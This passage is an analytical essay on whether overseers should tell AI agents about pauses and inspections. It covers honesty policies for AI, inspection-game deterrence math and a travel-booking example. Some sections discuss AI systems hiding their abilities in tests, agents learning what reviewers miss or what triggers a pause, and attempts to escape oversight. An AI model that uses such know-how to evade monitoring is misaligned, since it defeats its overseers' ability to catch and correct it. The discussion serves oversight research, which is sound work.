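The practical reason to announce a pause is that the agent can then check what has changed. Without a notice, it may act on stale information, as the models in the TicToc tests often did. Stating only the elapsed time may not be enough, because this hardly improved those models' decisions. A useful notice would also tell the agent what to do, such as checking prices and reservations again before spending money.

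Openness may also make an overseer's later statements more believable. Finnveden expects that developers may one day want to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. They might pay a system to reveal its real goals, for example, or to stop hiding its abilities in tests. The system would have good reason to doubt the offer, because people control its memory and its inputs, and developers regularly test such systems with invented scenarios. He makes three proposals, which developers could adopt separately or together:

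- never deceive an AI about a deal, or invent a situation that closely resembles one
- choose a particular string of text and always be honest when it is present
- compensate an AI that harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if they had deceived it.

None of these proposals forbids silent pauses in general. Finnveden thinks deception about safety measures is so different from honest negotiation that a simple policy could allow such deception but forbid it in negotiations. He is more worried about experiments that imitate deals, and admits that his rule against scenarios "too similar" to real deals is vague.

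Finnveden mentions pauses while discussing how an AI could check whether a company had really made a promise. The AI could browse the public internet, but a determined deceiver could fake the results by "repeatedly pausing an AI" and making up web pages to match its searches. Hidden pauses could therefore help an overseer defeat one of the few independent checks available to the agent. Finnveden expects this to be harder than forging documents in advance, but an agent that knows its overseers hide pauses still has some reason to trust its searches less.

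False denials would damage trust more than silence would. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that someone paused it during the last hour, and it asks. If its overseers never lie, the answer "no" reduces that chance to zero, but if they always say "no", the chance stays at 30%. They then can't reassure an agent that has mistaken a slow server for tampering, even though their answer is true.

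The moral argument depends on whether AI systems are or could become moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Finnveden writes that if they are, deceiving them in certain ways may be wrong, though he says morality is not his main subject. He thinks it would be especially bad to beg an AI for its trust and then immediately betray it. He considers deception about safety measures acceptable if the company otherwise tries to treat its systems well. He would also tell some copies of the AI about the practice and let them object or negotiate, although he is unsure whether one copy can speak for another with a different prompt.

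An overseer could apply this suggestion to pauses by asking a copy of the agent beforehand whether it objects to unannounced inspections. A silent pause seems a minor wrong at most, since the agent computes nothing during it and every run already contains unexplained gaps. If the pause does wrong the agent, it would have to be by giving it false beliefs or by subjecting it to an inspection it had no chance to refuse. The case that the agent is wronged is stronger when an overseer rewrites a day of emails to keep a pause secret.

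### What developers have promised

Anthropic calls pausing a "null action" that is rarely harmful. It wants Claude to comply if the request genuinely comes from the company, and to express any disagreement openly instead of ignoring or undermining the instruction. This applies to requests the model can read, but an overseer who stops the harness between two calls to the model doesn't need its cooperation.

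The constitution is less definite about what the company owes the model. Anthropic promises to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation". Askell and colleagues later write that they care about being honest with Claude, but are still considering how to balance this against other aims, such as testing it in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to try for real. They acknowledge that the company has more information and power than the model. They aim at least "to help Claude trust us when it counts". They call Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and say that research on Claude raises questions about what consent it can give.

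These are statements of intent, and applying them to a particular pause takes interpretation. The agent does seem to need to know about a three-hour gap in the middle of a live task, but it probably doesn't need to know exactly when someone read its log.

Pause notices also have to be worded carefully because they could be forged. The constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but says it can be less wary when such a message asks for more caution. A forged notice telling an agent to recheck its prices would do little harm, but one saying that a supervisor had approved all outstanding payments during the pause could do a great deal. Overseers could reduce this danger by limiting pause notices to the time, the length of the gap and advice to recheck, and never using them to grant permissions.

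Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns Finnveden's proposals into rules for an imaginary AI company. The company would put some statements between honesty tags and commit not to deceive its models in those statements. It would train models to recognise the tags, filter them out of users' messages, log every authorised use and publish a compliance report every quarter. It would also keep the prompts and context from experiments in which it deceived a model, so it could compensate the model later.

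Forethought intends the tags for rare occasions when a lot depends on a model trusting a statement it might otherwise doubt. A routine pause notice would not qualify, but an assurance that nobody had altered an agent's memory during a pause might. Leaving out the tags would not suggest that a statement was false, so an agent could still believe an ordinary notice without them.

The draft makes two exceptions. False statements between tags may appear in the text used for a model's initial training, for example in public discussions of the policy. The company may also put false statements between tags when it attacks a model to test its defences, provided it has trained that model not to rely on the tags. Finnveden accepts that a company may have to choose between a model it can test on every plausible input and one it can communicate with credibly. Pause notices involve the same choice on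 a smaller scale. To find out whether an agent falls for forged notices, testers have to send it some, and an agent that expects forgeries has reason to doubt a genuine notice.

Forethought calls the draft a rough research note based on a few days' thought. It is not sure that this is the best version of the policy, or that such a policy is the best way to achieve credible communication. It also leaves open how the company could change the rules and how firmly each rule would bind it.

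### Announcing the odds but not the moment

Overseers can also take a middle course by telling the agent that they will pause and inspect it at random, and how often, without announcing each pause. If the agent asks about a pause, they never deny it.

The promise never to deny a pause needs a further rule, because an agent could ask after every step and learn from truthful answers when it was paused. The overseers can refuse to discuss pauses until the task is over, but they have to refuse every time. If they answered "no" whenever there had been no pause, the agent could infer a pause from any refusal.

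Inspection games, a branch of game theory applied to arms control and tax audits among other things, help to show when such a policy works. An inspector with limited resources checks on someone who is tempted to break a rule. Suppose that breaking the rule gains an agent 1 if nobody catches it and costs it 9 if somebody does, and that obeying is worth 0. If the overseer inspects with probability *q* and an inspection always reveals a violation, the average value of a violation is

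(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*.

The agent's average gain from breaking the rule is zero when the rate *q* is 0.1 and negative when *q* is higher. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* gives the general formula for this critical rate, which is the gain from a violation divided by the punishment. The punishment here is 10, because being caught takes the agent from +1 to −9.

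Whether the agent knows the inspection rate makes a large difference. Suppose first that the overseer announces nothing. If the agent always obeyed, the overseer would have no reason to inspect, and the agent could then break the rule safely. The only stable outcome is therefore for the overseer to inspect at random and the agent to break the rule at random. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the violation rate as the cost of an inspection divided by the overseer's reward for catching a violation. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch is worth 20, the agent breaks the rule 5% of the time. A harsher punishment doesn't change the violation rate. Doubling the punishment from 10 to 20 only halves the inspection rate, to 5%.

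Now suppose the overseer commits to a rate of 10% and the agent knows it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that in the stable outcome, the agent always obeys, although the overseer inspects no more often than before. At exactly 10% the agent neither gains nor loses by violating, so in practice an overseer would choose a slightly higher rate. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that it applies naturally to inspection problems. An overseer who hides the whole policy may still catch violations, but gives up this deterrent.

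Individual inspections still have to be unpredictable. Suppose an overseer plans exactly ten pauses in a task of 100 steps, and the agent notices the tenth after step 60. It then knows that it won't be paused during the remaining 40 steps. *Recursive Inspection Games* reports a similar limit in a result by Maschler, where the inspected party is certain to obey only while inspections remain. The overseer can avoid this by giving each step an independent 10% chance of a pause. Even an agent that noticed every pause would then face the same risk at the next step.

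Logs let an overseer make random inspections less often. If a violation leaves a permanent record and each inspection covers the whole log, later inspections can also catch it. If there are 20 steps at which an inspection could catch a violation, inspecting at a rate of about 0.5% per step gives a 10% chance of catching it overall. Violations near the end of the task leave fewer such steps, so the overseer would also need to review some finished runs.

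### Where the calculation may fail for an AI

The 10% threshold depends on several assumptions. The table shows how it changes when one of them is different.

| Situation | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10% |
| An inspection reveals only half of violations | 20% |
| The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the overseer is bluffing and never inspects | 20% |
| An undetected violation gains 100 instead of 1 | About 92% |
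| Being caught costs the agent nothing | 100% |

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for inspections that miss violations. In the example, the probability of inspection needed to deter a violation is 0.1 divided by the probability that an inspection catches it. If inspections catch the violation less than 10% of the time, even constant inspection does not deter it. A language model may produce actions too numerous or too obscure for a reviewer to understand, and an agent that knows what the reviewer tends to miss can choose violations of that kind.

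It is also unclear what would count as a punishment. If the overseer only blocks a forbidden action and lets the agent continue, the agent loses nothing by trying. Ending the task or modifying the agent might be a real loss to it, but would also give an agent that plans ahead more reason to prevent inspections altogether. Random inspection is therefore better suited to small violations than to attempts to escape oversight, which the overseer has to make impossible.

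*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* points out that the standard solution also assumes perfectly rational players. A language model may not weigh gains against risks. If training has given it a habit of getting around restrictions, it may do so however often overseers inspect it. Inspections would still find some violations, but announcing the inspections would not prevent any.

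Finally, the agent has to believe the announced rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes an inspector who decides whether to inspect by using a roulette wheel or a similar device whose probability can be verified. An AI agent would struggle to check such a device because it sees mostly what its overseers show it. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic method that a language model could use to verify a message within its own computation, and a model that used outside tools would have to trust them. Overseers could instead build a track record by publishing the times of all pauses after each task. At a rate of 10%, a task of 1,000 steps should contain about 100 pauses, so only 60 would be strong evidence that the overseers had inspected less often than they claimed. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the records were genuine.

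### Three hours in the middle of a booking

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip for eight people. At 11:00 it has seats reserved for all of them until noon, and it has promised the travellers an answer by then. An overseer pauses it, reads its log, finds nothing wrong and lets it continue at 14:00. In the meantime, the reservation has expired, the fare has risen and two travellers have written to ask what is happening.

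| Policy | What the agent knows | What it may do wrong | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the pause | Nothing, unless it checks the time or finds a change | Try to pay for the expired seats, or tell the travellers that it is still before noon | How the agent behaved without warning, and whether it notices the gap |
| Announce the pause | When it stopped, for how long and why | Treat the review as approval of its whole plan, or learn what triggers a pause | How it behaved before the pause, and how it behaves after a known review |
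| Disclose random pauses but not their timing | That someone may have paused it | Make the same mistakes as under concealment if it doesn't check the time | How it behaves when an inspection is always possible |

Hiding the pause gives the overseer a clean record of the agent's work that morning but makes its behaviour in the afternoon harder to interpret. If the agent books seats at the higher fare without asking anyone, it may have been careless, or it may not have known that three hours had passed. Setting the agent's clock back would make this worse, because the agent could check the time and still send the travellers a false message.

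An agent that is told about a pause has the best chance of repairing the damage. It can look up new fares, apologise for the delay and ask the travellers whether they accept the higher price. But if the overseer was only looking for security problems, the agent might wrongly conclude that someone had also approved its choice of flight. The overseer should therefore tell the agent what the review covered, or that the review was not an approval.

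Warning the agent that random pauses may happen does little for the travellers by itself. The agent knew in the morning that it might be paused, but at 14:00 it still doesn't know that its reservation has expired. The overseer could solve this by revealing how long a gap lasted but not what caused it. After any gap of more than ten minutes, the harness would give the current time and tell the agent to recheck everything that might have changed. The wording would be the same after a server failure, a slow approval or an inspection.

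With such a notice, the agent could help the travellers almost as much as it could after a full announcement. It could truthfully tell them that its session had been inactive, though not why. It might still suspect an inspection, since few ordinary delays last three hours, but it would have no confirmation to help it work out what the monitor misses. For live tasks, this seems better than silence or a full account of every review.

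None of these policies brings back the original seats. If the inspection is routine, the overseer can wait until the agent has paid, or ask a person to meet the noon deadline. If there are signs of serious misconduct, stopping the agent at once may be worth the higher fare.

### The legal duty to allow interruption

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but would not normally include a travel-booking agent.

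The article covers what human overseers can understand and do. It neither requires nor forbids telling the system about an interruption. However, the requirement of a safe state does affect how a pause should work. An overseer who halts an agent between two dependent actions, such as closing one valve and opening another, may leave the agent's surroundings dangerous even if the agent resumes perfectly.

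These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

Some companies' own rules will apply sooner. Anthropic's new usage policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* (2026), an article on a French technology site. Under the policy, when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment must go into a safe state if the AI is disconnected. The policy also forbids prolonged and pointless cruelty towards Anthropic's models, but still allows researchers to test their limits.
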